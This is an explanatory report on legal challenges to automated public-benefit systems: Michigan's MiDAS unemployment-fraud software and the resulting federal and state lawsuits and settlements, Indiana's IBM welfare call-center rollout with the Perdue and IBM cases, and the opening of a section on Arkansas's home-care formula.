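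Batchelder also described what happened to people who tried to contest a finding. State auditors found that the agency had left more than 90 percent of calls to the number printed on its notices unanswered. Claimants who appealed arrived at their hearings without knowing the evidence against them, because nobody there had access to MiDAS or to paper copies. The agency later began sending its reasons privately to the administrative law judges. When some judges objected, it stopped letting them hear fraud appeals. At that stage of the case, Batchelder had to read disputed evidence in the claimants' favor.

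The table shows what the agency charged three of the five people who brought the federal suit.

| Plaintiff | Benefits | Penalty | Total | How the plaintiff reported finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patti Jo Cahoo | $7,095 | $28,380 | $35,475 | Credit report, while preparing for bankruptcy |
| Kristen Mendyk | $9,355 | $22,702 | $32,748.15, with interest of $691.15 | New benefit claim in 2017 |
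| Michelle Davison | $6,222 | $740 | $6,962 | Seized tax refund |

Batchelder's opinion twice gives Cahoo's debt as $34,475, although the agency demanded $35,475 in the letter that the opinion quotes. The opinion's total for Mendyk is about $10 too high. Davison's penalty is far below four times her overpayment, presumably because the agency treated only a small part of the overpayment as fraudulent.

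Batchelder gave the example of a claimant who draws $400 that the agency declares fraudulent four years later. The penalty would be $1,600, and interest of 1 percent a month, compounded daily for four years, would add $1,232. Her arithmetic is correct, but the agency does not seem to have charged interest this way. Mendyk's bill included about two months' interest on the whole debt, although Mendyk had stopped drawing benefits almost two years earlier, so interest seems to have started with the fraud finding.

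Cahoo filed for bankruptcy in September 2016. The agency sued her in the bankruptcy court the following January to prevent the bankruptcy from wiping out the debt it said she owed, then reversed its fraud finding about a month later and dropped the suit. She said she didn't know about the finding until she prepared to file, but admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails.

The agency took $5,983.71 from Mendyk between May 2014 and July 2016 by seizing her tax refund and garnishing her wages. It had mailed its questionnaires and findings to her ex-husband's house, which she said she had left in 2011. The post office returned several letters, including a 2014 demand for $30,080 and a 2016 notice that the agency had reconsidered her case. But Mendyk acknowledged that she had to keep her address current, and the agency's records show that she regularly checked her online account from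 January 10, 2014, four days before the last fraud finding.

Davison's former employer said she had quit, while she maintained that it had laid her off. In October 2014 MiDAS mailed a questionnaire to her address in Flint. A notice the agency sent there two weeks later came back as undeliverable. On December 29 she called the agency and gave her new address, a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire. Seventeen days after the call, it issued the fraud finding and mailed it to the shelter. Davison said she never received it, but she admitted that she did not check her mail consistently, and she had often checked her online account.

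Hyon Pak answered three fraud questionnaires in September 2012, a year before MiDAS went live. He ignored two more that arrived in October, apparently because he thought they were duplicates. On December 29, 2014, the agency issued four fraud findings against him, and in 2016 it took his tax refund. Pak said he had not known about the findings until then, but someone, possibly his wife, had logged in to his account on the day they were issued.

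The agency or a judge eventually cleared Cahoo, Davison and Pak of fraud. Their due process claims could still fail if they had known about the proceedings, because that knowledge usually defeats such a claim, however poor the official notice was.

### The federal suit

The Eleventh Amendment generally prevents people from suing a state for damages in federal court. In March 2017, claimants therefore sued nineteen agency employees and three contractors: FAST, CSG and the software company SAS Institute. Their main claim relied on Section 1983, a federal law that allows suits against people who use state authority to violate constitutional rights.

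The employees asked the courts to dismiss the case based on qualified immunity, the rule that officials are not personally liable for damages unless they broke clearly established law. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim go ahead. It had to assume the truth of the complaint, which alleged that the agency ended people's benefits as soon as MiDAS found fraud, then seized their money without giving them a real chance to object. The U.S. Supreme Court had long required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments, as in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, or fired a public employee for cause. The Sixth Circuit concluded that any reasonable official would have known these rules applied, even though the software was new. It also noted that "MiDAS did not create itself" and refused to let the employees blame the computer.

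The court rejected the claimants' other constitutional claims. According to Justia, they had not alleged that officials singled them out for discriminatory treatment, and it was not clearly established that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, applied to such a case. The court also warned the claimants that they would later need evidence for their allegations.

SAS left the case in 2020. According to BSP (2020), the law firm that represented SAS, the district court found that the claimants had no standing to sue the company because neither it nor its product had played any part in the harm they alleged.

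### Why there was no federal class action

The claimants wanted to represent everyone whose fraud finding had involved MiDAS, about 67,000 people by their estimate. Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to let them in December 2020. He saw "strong evidence that MiDAS's built-in procedures failed to satisfy rudimentary due process requirements." But a class action has to answer questions that matter to everyone's claim at once, and MiDAS had harmed people in different ways. Some had received confusing notices and others none. Income spreading had affected only some of them, and the amount of staff involvement in their cases varied.

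The biggest obstacle was actual notice. The court would have had to find out what each of thousands of people knew to decide whether the agency had treated them unfairly.

Lawson thought a class action might benefit one group: people whom the agency had found guilty only because they did not return a questionnaire. The five plaintiffs were poorly placed to represent them. Cahoo, Mendyk and Cole had filed for bankruptcy, which requires people to list everything they own, including any lawsuit they could bring. The right to sue then passes to the bankruptcy trustee, who acts for the creditors. None of the three had listed a claim against the agency or its contractors, so the defendants argued that they no longer had the right to sue. Lawson expected this dispute to take up much of the case. The problem was likely to affect many other claimants too, since people with the largest debts had the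 most reason to file for bankruptcy.

Suzette Heathcote, whom MiDAS had flagged through income spreading, asked to join the suit a month later and lead a new attempt at a class action. By then the suit was nearly four years old. Her lawyer, who had represented her during the MiDAS period, told the court he had been "willing to sit back" while others pursued the case. Lawson ruled that she was too late, and the Sixth Circuit later agreed.

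The refusal to certify a class left people free to sue individually. But few would find it worthwhile to pay for years of litigation over a few thousand dollars, and by then the time limits had probably run out for most.

### The case against the contractors

In March 2021 Lawson decided which claims a jury could hear. He dismissed Pak's claim because Pak had received and answered the older questionnaires, which explained the accusation. He also dismissed the claims against three managers, including the head of collections, because there was no evidence that they had approved the forms or policies. That left Sharon Moffet-Massey, Stephen Geskey, FAST and CSG as defendants. Lawson declined to rule for the claimants because they still had to prove how the poor notices had affected them.

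FAST and CSG argued that the state had made the decisions and was responsible for the results. To hold them liable, the claimants had to show that the harm would not have occurred without the contractors' work and was a foreseeable result of it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found enough evidence on both points for a trial.

CSG had advised the agency to use income spreading and had helped write the request for a system that could decide every type of issue without staff. Lawson compared CSG to a probation department that recommends a treatment program to a judge. The judge decides, but the department can still be liable because judges can be expected to follow its advice. In this opinion he called income spreading "falsified evidence," much harsher language than he had used three months earlier, when he accepted it as a way to investigate overpayments. CSG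 would have had a reasonable defense at trial, at least about the forms, because it had also recommended clearer questionnaires and the agency had not adopted them.

Lawson found FAST's argument more persuasive, because the company may have had very little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had built the system, may have helped write the forms, and had promised that its product would comply with federal and state law. FAST also claimed to have acted in good faith, a defense that courts allow private parties who relied on a law later struck down. Lawson held that FAST had relied only on its client's instructions, and that Michigan law had already required the agency's representatives to examine claims.

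Lawson ruled that Cahoo's own claim belonged to her bankruptcy estate and that he would dismiss it unless she got it back from the trustee before trial. Mendyk's trustee had already authorized her to continue.

### Why the two supervisors won in 2023

Moffet-Massey and Geskey appealed before any trial, as officials who claim qualified immunity may do. A court considering such a claim asks whether the official violated the Constitution and whether the law on that point was clearly established at the time. It can start with either question, and if the answer to either is no, the official wins.

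In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled 2–1 for both supervisors. Chief Judge Sutton, writing for the majority, answered only the second question and said the court "need not decide today" whether the questionnaires and notices had violated the Due Process Clause. The ruling therefore did not declare the MiDAS procedures constitutional.

The majority stood by the 2019 decision but said the facts differed from those in the complaint, which had alleged that the agency cut people off while they were receiving benefits. The evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost current payments. In each case, MiDAS had found fraud in a benefit period that had already ended, and the agency had taken money or denied new benefits months or years later.

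That delay gave the plaintiffs a chance to object, at least on paper. The agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and two notices of determination. They had 30 days to protest before the finding became final, and could then appeal to an administrative law judge, a state commission and the courts. The majority found that *Goldberg*, which concerned payments that people were still receiving, did not clearly apply to collecting money already paid. The plaintiffs had cited no earlier case that ruled against a procedure like this one. Several earlier rulings had upheld similar procedures, including one that accepted a notice split between two letters.

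The majority called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy." It said that letting a computer program judge someone's intent made no sense, and neither did income spreading or the heavy penalties. But it would have reached the same result if employees had carried out every step by hand.

It also narrowed the case to the content of the forms, because Lawson had not held the two supervisors responsible for the automatic decisions or for how the agency delivered its notices. This removed one of the plaintiffs' better arguments. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006) the U.S. Supreme Court held that when a certified letter comes back undelivered, a state must take further reasonable steps to notify the owner before selling a house for unpaid taxes. The Sixth Circuit acknowledged that this helped Mendyk and Davison, whose mail had come back, but neither side had produced evidence that Moffet-Massey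 or Geskey was responsible for handling returned mail.

Batchelder disagreed about when the agency had taken the plaintiffs' property. She thought it did so when it issued the determination, which declared them guilty, disqualified them from benefits and imposed the debt, so nothing after that, including the appeals, could count as a prior hearing. Only the questionnaire came before the determination, and Lawson had found that it fell woefully short of stating the accusation. The majority pointed out that the form invited people to add a statement and evidence. Batchelder replied that the software ignored whatever they added unless they had chosen "Other."

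Her account is closer to how claimants experienced the system. The 30 days and the appeals helped only people who knew about the finding, and all four said they had not known or had not understood what they received. But the majority did not have to show that she was wrong about when the loss occurred, only that no earlier case had settled the question. A common complaint about qualified immunity is that when a court stops at the second question, it also leaves the law unsettled for the next group of officials.

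### The settlement with FAST and CSG

The immunity ruling did not cover the contractors, and the claims against them continued for another seven months. The plaintiffs dropped the suit in the week of January 19, 2024, according to *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024). The four plaintiffs settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. That would be $45,000 each if they divided it equally and paid nothing to their lawyers.

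Lawyers for both companies said the companies would clearly have won at trial. FAST's lawyers added that the plaintiffs had conceded the company was not responsible for any of the alleged harm. The plaintiffs' lawyers said their clients were pleased. The size of the payment, after almost seven years of litigation, does not show which side had the stronger case. No jury considered whether a company that builds or recommends such a system should pay for the results.

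### The state suit and its deadline

Grant Bauserman sued the UIA itself in September 2015 in the Michigan Court of Claims, which hears claims against the state. He relied on the due process clause of the Michigan constitution. Qualified immunity protects only individual officials, so it did not block his claim.

Bauserman also had a stronger case on the facts than the federal plaintiffs. The Michigan Supreme Court set out those facts in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency told him that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. On June 16, 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. In late September, three weeks after he sued, the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later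 returned the money.

Teddy Broe, who joined the suit, missed the agency's messages because he no longer used his online account. He wrote to appeal in April 2015, and the agency took his tax refunds in May. It first rejected his appeal as late, then ruled in his favor in November and repaid him.

The Sixth Circuit's majority relied on claimants' ability to appeal before the agency took anything. Bauserman's experience shows that an appeal did not always prevent a seizure, but the four people in the federal case had not appealed in time.

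The state suit almost failed because of its filing date. People suing the state had to give notice of their claim within six months of the event that caused it, and the agency said the six months began when it issued its findings. On that view, Bauserman's deadline passed in early June 2015, about two weeks before the agency took his refund. The Michigan Court of Appeals agreed in 2017 and ruled that the claims were too late.

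In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that decision for Bauserman and Broe. It held that the claim arises when the state first takes someone's property, so the six-month filing period began with the first seizure. The court dismissed the claim of a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, because he had not filed within six months of his first loss.

The ruling also shut out many people who had not sued. Bauserman filed on September 9, 2015, so the case could cover only people who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015. By then MiDAS had been issuing fraud findings for 17 months. Mendyk's losses began in May 2014, so someone in her position was too late, even though the agency kept garnishing her wages until 2016.

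The state and federal courts both treated the seizure, rather than the fraud finding, as the moment when claimants lost their property. This saved the claims of Bauserman and Broe, who would otherwise have missed the deadline. In the federal case, the same timing helped the two supervisors, because it meant that the notices and appeals came before the loss.

### Can people sue Michigan for violating its constitution?

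The agency's remaining argument was that Michigan law did not allow the suit. No provision of the state constitution expressly lets people recover money when the state denies them due process. A claim for damages based directly on a constitution is called a constitutional tort, and Michigan's highest court had never settled when one was available. In 1987 it had allowed for the possibility "in appropriate cases," and in 2020 it divided evenly on the question.

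On July 26, 2022, the court ruled for the claimants by four votes to three. Justice Cavanagh wrote that a right has to come with a remedy, or the state could choose whether to respect it. Enforcing the constitution is the job of the courts, which can award money unless one of two exceptions applies:

- The constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right.
- Another branch has already provided an adequate remedy, meaning one that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would.

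Neither exception applied to Bauserman and Broe. The due process clause does not assign its enforcement to the legislature. The state's unemployment law lets people appeal a benefit decision, but the majority held that it offered no adequate remedy for the two men's claim that the agency had used MiDAS to take their property without a fair process. The court also held that the state can be liable for its employees' violations even when they were not following an official policy.

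Justice Viviano, joined by Justice Zahra, argued in dissent that only the legislature can create a right to damages. He said courts can order the state to stop violating the constitution, but deciding when taxpayers should pay compensation is a different kind of power. He also thought the majority's test would give legislators no guidance, because a remedy would be adequate only if it matched what the court itself would have designed. Justice Clement, dissenting separately, objected that the claimants had not asked the court to replace the narrower test the lower courts had been using. She agreed with Viviano that the claimants would have lost under that test.

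The dissenters had a fair point about predictability. Justice Welch, who voted with the majority, shared some of the concern and would have allowed such suits only for rights in the constitution's opening Declaration of Rights. But a court order to stop would have done little for Bauserman, because by the time he sued, the agency had already taken his money and turned off its automatic fraud findings.

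Like the Sixth Circuit in 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court had to assume that the allegations were true. It decided that the claimants could seek damages and sent the case back to the Court of Claims, where they would still have had to prove that the agency had denied them due process.

### Who received the $20 million

The state settled less than three months later. Attorney General Dana Nessel announced the agreement on October 20, 2022, and said in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *SOM Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) that "all legal issues relative to the case have been decided." The courts had decided whether the claimants could sue for damages, but not whether MiDAS had violated their rights. The state would have had a hard time defending the system on that question. Legislators had already set aside the money in a larger bill, according to CBS News' *Michigan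 to pay $20M to people wrongly accused of fraud*.

The settlement did not cover everyone the agency had wrongly accused (Michigan Public, 2022). The State of Michigan (2023) set two main conditions. The agency had to have issued the first fraud finding through its auto-adjudication process between October 1, 2013, and August 31, 2015, and first collected money from the person on or after March 9, 2015.

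Judge Douglas Shapiro of the Court of Claims gave the settlement final approval on January 29, 2024. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 of them, or 39 percent, had filed claims. That is equal to about 6 percent of the 49,910 people the agency counted in its review of MiDAS fraud findings, though some of the 49,910 had committed fraud or had never lost money.

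MIRS attributes the small size of the class to the 2019 deadline ruling, which reduced an initial estimate of 40,000 people. The deadline cannot account for all of the difference, because the class also left out people whose cases had not gone through auto-adjudication and people from whom the agency had never collected anything.

Interest had raised the fund to nearly $21 million. Lawyers were to receive about $6.6 million, and administration and bank fees took a smaller amount. That left $13.2 million for the claimants, an average of about $4,100 each, in two pools:

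- **Economic loss, $8.8 million.** All 3,206 people shared this pool, for an average of about $2,745. It reimbursed the money the agency had taken and gave everyone an equal supplement of $1,139.
- **Hardship, $4.4 million.** This went to 969 people, about 30 percent of the claimants, for events such as bankruptcies and evictions. MIRS gives the average award as $4,131.

The reported figures are not fully consistent. MIRS puts the average reimbursement at $1,923 and the total at $5 million, but 3,206 × $1,923 is about $6.2 million. If the size of the pool and the supplement are right, the average reimbursement was about $1,600. The hardship awards total about $4.0 million, somewhat less than the pool.

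An average loss of $1,600 is much smaller than the debts in the federal case, which suggests that the agency had usually collected only part of what it demanded before it reversed its findings. Michael Pitt, a lawyer for the class, told Bridge Michigan (2024) that every member would receive "more than 100 percent of their losses." The supplement makes this plausible for the money the agency had seized, but it is less plausible for someone who received about $4,100 for a bankruptcy or an eviction. Bauserman and Broe were each to receive a further $15,000 for representing the others.

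The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced the approval the next day. The claimants expected their checks by the end of March, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

Only one person, Nakeya Brown, objected at the final hearing. She had traveled from Florida to tell Shapiro that the administrators had denied her claim, although the government first took her tax refund in April 2015, after the cutoff. An administrative law judge had ruled that she was not entitled to unemployment benefits because she had quit her hospital job. Brown told Shapiro she had not quit. He apologized and said he had no authority to change the earlier ruling.

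## What happened when Indiana replaced caseworkers with call centers and scanned files?

Indiana's new system cut the number of people receiving benefits without accusing anyone of fraud. Between October 2007 and May 2008, the state moved 59 of its 92 counties to the system. A year after a county switched, it had about 15 percent fewer people on food stamps and 24 percent fewer on cash aid than it would otherwise have had. Unlike MiDAS, which could decide a case by itself, Indiana's system still had people interview applicants and work on their cases, but no employee was responsible for a particular family.

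### The state's case for change

Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's system "America's worst welfare system" and complained of errors, fraud, waste and poor service, according to a 2018 Indiana Court of Appeals ruling. At the time, everyone who sought Medicaid, food stamps or TANF from the state's Family and Social Services Administration (FSSA) had a caseworker. The caseworker interviewed them, answered their questions, recorded changes and usually had their paper file at hand, according to the same court's *Sheila Perdue, et al. vs. Anne W. Murphy* (2010).

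State officials worried that these personal relationships invited fraud, according to Wu and Meyer (2023) in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*. One caseworker had conspired with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. But Indiana's food stamp error rates in fiscal 2007 were only slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan, so "worst" was an exaggeration, at least by that measure.

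The contract with IBM was to run for ten years and cost $1.3 billion. Daniels had announced it in November 2006 at $1.16 billion, according to The Nation. IBM led a group of companies that included Affiliated Computer Services (ACS). The new system was supposed to reduce fraud and administrative costs, move more recipients into work, and make applying easier.

The state kept control of policy and final eligibility decisions, which answered the objection that a company would be deciding who got help. But the contractors' employees would gather the evidence, and the state employees making final decisions could judge only what had reached the electronic file. They would not see a page that was lost before then.

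Texas tried this before Indiana did. It hired Accenture in 2005 to computerize eligibility decisions for its children's health insurance program, and canceled the contract in 2007 after a trial in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases.

### From cases to tasks

On March 19, 2007, about 70 percent of the FSSA's employees became ACS employees. Wu and Meyer put the number at roughly 1,500 of 2,200. That October, 12 mostly rural counties in north-central Indiana switched to the new system.

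People in those counties could apply online or by phone. The agency's computer scheduled an interview, usually by telephone. Afterward the applicant received State Form 2032, a checklist on which the interviewer marked the required proof, such as evidence of address, income or bank balances. An employee scanned the papers the applicant sent in and attached them to the electronic file, which they found by barcode, case number or Social Security number. Some regional service centers had document imaging centers for this work.

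The computer queued the remaining work as separate tasks and assigned them to employees. Applicants who called with a question spoke to a different operator each time.

A queue lets employees in one part of the state help with a backlog in another, and it makes collusion like the Indianapolis scheme harder because nobody controls a case from start to finish. But in Indiana it also meant that nobody knew a family well enough to notice a mistake. An operator who had just opened a file had no reason to question a record showing that the client never sent pay stubs, while a caseworker who had seen them might have.

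### How a missing page became a denial

If the agency did not have every required document by the deadline, it denied the application or ended the benefits of someone already enrolled. It recorded the reason as a three-digit code, such as 315 for "failure to cooperate in verifying income." The agency then sent a letter with the program's name, the application date and the standard phrase for the code, according to the Indiana Supreme Court's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). The letter did not identify the missing document.

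The phrase blamed the applicant, but lawyers for the applicants listed four ways in which the agency could reach this conclusion by mistake:

- The applicant had sent the document on time, but the agency had no record of it.
- The agency had asked for a document it had no right to request.
- The applicant had sent a different document with the same information, and the agency had rejected it.
- The agency had never properly asked for the document.

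According to an estimate in the 2010 ruling, 1.2 percent of the documents received remained "un-indexed," which presumably means that staff had not matched them to a case. People often had to send several documents, and one missing document could be enough for a denial. If each document had an independent 1.2 percent chance of remaining un-indexed, someone who sent ten would have about an 11 percent chance that at least one would be (1 − 0.988¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

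The backlog may have been a bigger problem. Wu and Meyer, citing the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, report that the number of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. The move to electronic files added to the paperwork because clients had to resubmit documents that the agency held only on paper.

Call centers left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. Operators who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denying an application early to make their work look more timely, then advised the applicant to reapply or appeal, either of which could take months. They did this in response to a performance target, not because the software required it, and it could harm an eligible person as much as a bad software rule could.

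When Indiana later sued IBM, it gave examples of the harm. One woman missed a renewal interview because she was in the hospital with terminal cancer, and she lost her benefits even though she called to explain. The state had an interest in making IBM look bad, but it was also describing its own programs.

The best-known case was that of Sheila Perdue of Madison County. According to her complaint, she had nerve damage in both ears and difficulty seeing, reading and understanding what people told her. She had received food stamps and Medicaid for three or four years when the agency scheduled a telephone interview in December 2007. She had trouble hearing the interviewer and asked to meet in person, but the agency refused. She then went to its help center in Anderson, where staff would not help her prepare her documents.

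Perdue sent in what she could. In January 2008 the agency told her that it had denied her food stamps, partly because she had not returned a signed form, and that it was ending her Medicaid for failure to cooperate. She did not know what she had done wrong, and she did not appeal.

### Why the state stopped

Indiana went ahead with the rollout despite these problems. It added 27 counties in March 2008 and 20 more in May. It had planned to reach all 92 but halted the expansion in January 2009. The 59 counties that had switched accounted for 48 percent of the state's caseload. Indianapolis, South Bend and the northwest of the state never switched.

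The state asked IBM for a corrective action plan in March 2009, and the two sides agreed on one in July. In October the state gave notice that it would end the contract in December, less than three years after signing it.

IBM was not responsible for everything that went wrong. Applications rose sharply in the 2008 recession, and natural disasters that year further strained the system, according to a dissent in the Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019). The state had also expanded IBM's duties eleven times.

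The replacement, known as the hybrid system, kept the call centers but returned eligibility decisions to local offices, where people could meet staff face to face, as The Indiana Lawyer's *COA upholds $78 million for state in IBM suit, awards IBM interest* also describes. This required more employees and office space. It did not necessarily give each family its own caseworker again, since the state was still fighting a court order to provide one for Perdue.

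### Comparing the counties

Because the state stopped partway, economists could compare counties that had switched with counties that had not. Derek Wu, then at the University of Chicago, presented early results on a poster at the American Economic Association's 2021 meeting. Wu reported in *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* that declines were larger in poor and sparsely populated counties, and that the households that lost benefits were more likely to include children or people with disabilities.

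Wu and Bruce Meyer then obtained state records on nearly 3 million recipients and linked them to tax data. They published their estimates in July 2023 and revised the paper in October 2024 (Wu 2025). The paper, *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, is forthcoming in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in enrollment in the automated counties with the change over the same period elsewhere. They left out Marion and Lake counties, the state's two largest, because they were too different from the counties that had switched, leaving 31 counties for comparison. The automated counties were poorer and more rural, but the method allows for such differences as long as enrollment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the new system. Food stamp enrollment in the two groups had moved in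 parallel for 18 years.

Six months after the switch, the share of people on food stamps had fallen by 10 percent in the first group of counties and by 3 percent or less in the other two. Meanwhile, the recession was pushing enrollment up, and it was rising steadily in the counties that had kept their caseworkers. Without that comparison, the later stages might have seemed to go fairly well.

The table shows how much lower Wu and Meyer estimate enrollment was because of the new system.

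| Program | One year after the switch | Average over three years | Average over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps (SNAP) | 15% | 10.1% | 7.4% |
| Cash aid (TANF) | 24% | 19.0% | 13.2% |
| Medicaid | 4% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The estimates for food stamps and cash aid over the first three years are the most certain. The Medicaid estimate is less certain, and it is not statistically significant when the economists allow for the possibility that counties in the same stage of the rollout shared other influences.

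The Medicaid decline also seems to have lasted longest. Four years after the state ended IBM's system, Medicaid enrollment was still 2 percent lower in the affected counties than in the others. The food stamp gap was 3 percent but could have been due to chance. The cash aid gap had closed, probably because time limits would have removed most of the original recipients by then anyway.

The recession and the disasters do not explain these gaps. Unemployment changed similarly in both groups of counties, and leaving out the 26 counties that suffered severe floods in 2008 made little difference. Comparisons with border counties in neighboring states gave similar results. Enrollment in Social Security and Medicare, which the new system did not handle, showed almost no gap. The recession may still have made the new system perform worse, but counties still using the old one went through the same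 recession and enrolled more people.

The study cannot show which part of the change caused the damage, because the affected counties lost their assigned caseworkers, moved to scanned files and began relying on a private contractor's call centers all at once.

### Who lost benefits?

Enrollment may have fallen because the system was catching people who did not qualify, as the state had hoped. The share of Indiana's food stamp cases with overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, which is some evidence for this. But the data cover the whole state, so they can't show whether the decline came from the automated counties.

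In the automated counties, people newly joining food stamps had incomes 8.9 percent lower than the comparison with other counties would predict. This suggests that the added difficulty of applying deterred better-off applicants, many of whom may still have been eligible. People leaving the program had incomes 7.9 percent lower than expected, were 5.1 percent more likely to be disabled, and had been on food stamps 9.3 percent longer. At renewal, the system was removing people who were more likely to need the help.

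Wu and Meyer attribute the difference to who applies and who renews. Some first-time applicants can manage without the benefit and may give up when applying becomes a nuisance. People renewing their benefits are worse off on average, and those who drop out are often the ones least able to cope with the paperwork.

Several findings suggest that paperwork caused the drop in enrollment. Cash aid recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year. Among people who had been enrolled in all three programs before the switch, cash aid enrollment fell by 11.5 percent over three years, food stamp enrollment by 4.2 percent and Medicaid enrollment by almost nothing. Since these were the same people, differences in their circumstances can't explain the gaps between programs. The rise in people leaving cash aid came entirely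 from cases that included an adult, who might have earnings to document, rather than from cases that covered only children, which required much less proof.

Applying online does not have to reduce enrollment. In 2012 Virginia let people apply for and renew the same three benefits through a website called CommonHelp. Before that, they had to mail the paperwork or deliver it by hand. Cholli and Wu (2026), in *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net*, estimate that the change raised the number of people receiving more than one benefit by an average of 57,000, or 4.1 percent, over three years. Between 38 and 62 percent of the growth came from people already enrolled in one program, who were especially disadvantaged.

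Like Virginia's reform, Indiana's made paperwork easier to submit, at least for people comfortable with a computer or telephone, but it removed the caseworkers who would have helped them get it right.

### Perdue v. Gargano

The ACLU of Indiana, a civil liberties group, sued the FSSA in March 2008 on behalf of Perdue and others who had lost benefits. The plaintiffs sought changes to the agency's practices, not damages.

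They argued first that the denial letters violated due process. Judge David Dreyer of the Marion Superior Court disagreed. He reasoned that the process as a whole was fair because the agency had already told applicants, through the interview, Form 2032 and a toll-free number, what they needed to provide.

This reasoning is weak because an applicant who believed they had sent everything on the list could learn nothing by rereading it. They did not know which document was in dispute, so to appeal they would have had to prove that they had sent them all. The Indiana Court of Appeals reversed Dreyer on this point in 2010, noting that the agency's lawyers could not explain why a caseworker who had found a document missing could not name it.

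The Indiana Supreme Court also ruled against the agency on the letters in March 2012, relying on *Goldberg v. Kelly* and later federal rulings about benefit notices. A phrase such as "failure to cooperate in verifying income" gave only the agency's conclusion. Due process required the individual facts behind it, including what the person had to do and how they had fallen short. A letter that met this standard might say that the agency had not received the applicant's pay stubs for May. The applicant could then send them or show that they already had. The court pointed out that detailed reasons help the agency too, because they let people correct its mistakes.

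The agency won on food stamps. Federal law bars a household that "refuses to cooperate" from receiving them, and the plaintiffs argued that failing to produce a document was not a refusal. Two lower courts had agreed with them. The Supreme Court held that the agency could deny food stamps to an applicant who failed to cooperate, and sent the plaintiffs' related claims back to the trial court, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Court rules FSSA notices are unconstitutional*. Applicants could therefore still be denied food stamps over an incomplete application, but they would not be labeled frauds for it, as people in Michigan could be for not answering a form.

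Perdue had also sued under federal disability law. Dreyer had forbidden the agency to end her benefits for failure to cooperate unless it gave her a caseworker or similar help. The state objected that there was no evidence the agency had known about her disability. The Supreme Court held that she was entitled to reasonable accommodation, but not necessarily to a caseworker. An in-person interview and help with the forms might be enough, for example.

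The ACLU of Indiana credits the ruling with changes to how the agency handles applications and renewals. By the time of the 2010 appeal, the agency had already stopped using its vaguest code, "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility," but had not formally promised not to use it again. The 2012 ruling required better letters regardless of which code the agency used, but it did not give applicants a general right to have one person handle their case.

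### Indiana v. IBM

The state and IBM sued each other for breach of contract. After a six-week trial, Dreyer, who had also heard Perdue's case, ruled for IBM in July 2012. He found that the state had not proved a material breach, meaning one that defeats the main purpose of the contract. Including an earlier award, the state owed IBM $52 million, according to Law360's *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract* (2012). Dreyer blamed both sides, describing "a perfect storm of misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition."

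In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court reversed the central finding. It held that IBM's failures, taken together and judged against the contract as a whole, did amount to a material breach. IBM could keep $49.5 million in fees it had already won, but the state was entitled to damages. A new trial judge, Heather Welch, calculated the final amount as follows:

- $125 million to the state for the extra cost of moving to the hybrid system
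- $3 million to the state for other losses
- less $49,510,795 in fees owed to IBM
- less about $311,000, apparently for additional work that IBM had done
- a balance of $78,178,109 owed to the state

The Indiana Supreme Court upheld this result in June 2019. IBM was also due 6 percent annual interest on its $49.5 million, and that October the court ruled that the interest would run from March 14, 2018, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Supreme Court reduces interest for IBM in dispute with state*. The interest would come to about $3 million a year.

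Nearly all of the state's damages depended on whether the hybrid system replaced what IBM had promised or was something new. The Court of Appeals had called the two systems "essentially the same," so IBM had to pay the extra cost. Justice Slaughter disagreed because IBM had agreed to build a centralized system with call centers, and the state had then chosen a more expensive one with more offices and staff. The state had also tried to buy the hybrid from IBM as an addition to the contract, which suggests that the contract did not already include it. Slaughter would have applied a $3 million cap to these costs, which would probably have left IBM with a net gain of about $47 million.

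His argument about the contract is persuasive, though the state would not have needed a replacement so soon if the original system had worked. He also warned that technology companies might now charge the state more, or refuse to work for it, if they could be made to pay for a system different from the one they agreed to build.

The damages compensated the state for its costs of changing systems and included nothing for the people who had lost food stamps, cash aid or medical coverage.

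## How did Arkansas's formula set home-care hours, and what did the courts strike down?

In January 2016, Arkansas began using a formula instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of Medicaid home care people received each week. Nearly half of the people the state reassessed in the first months lost hours. In May 2018, a state judge barred the formula because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The state then readopted the formula with notice and hearings, and the judge lifted the ban in October. No court ruled that setting hours by formula was itself illegal.

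### What changed in 2016

The program, ARChoices, serves people aged 65 or over and younger adults with physical disabilities. The Arkansas Department of Human Services created it in January 2016 by merging two older programs. The one for older people had allowed up to 48 hours of care a week in practice, and the one for younger adults up to 56.

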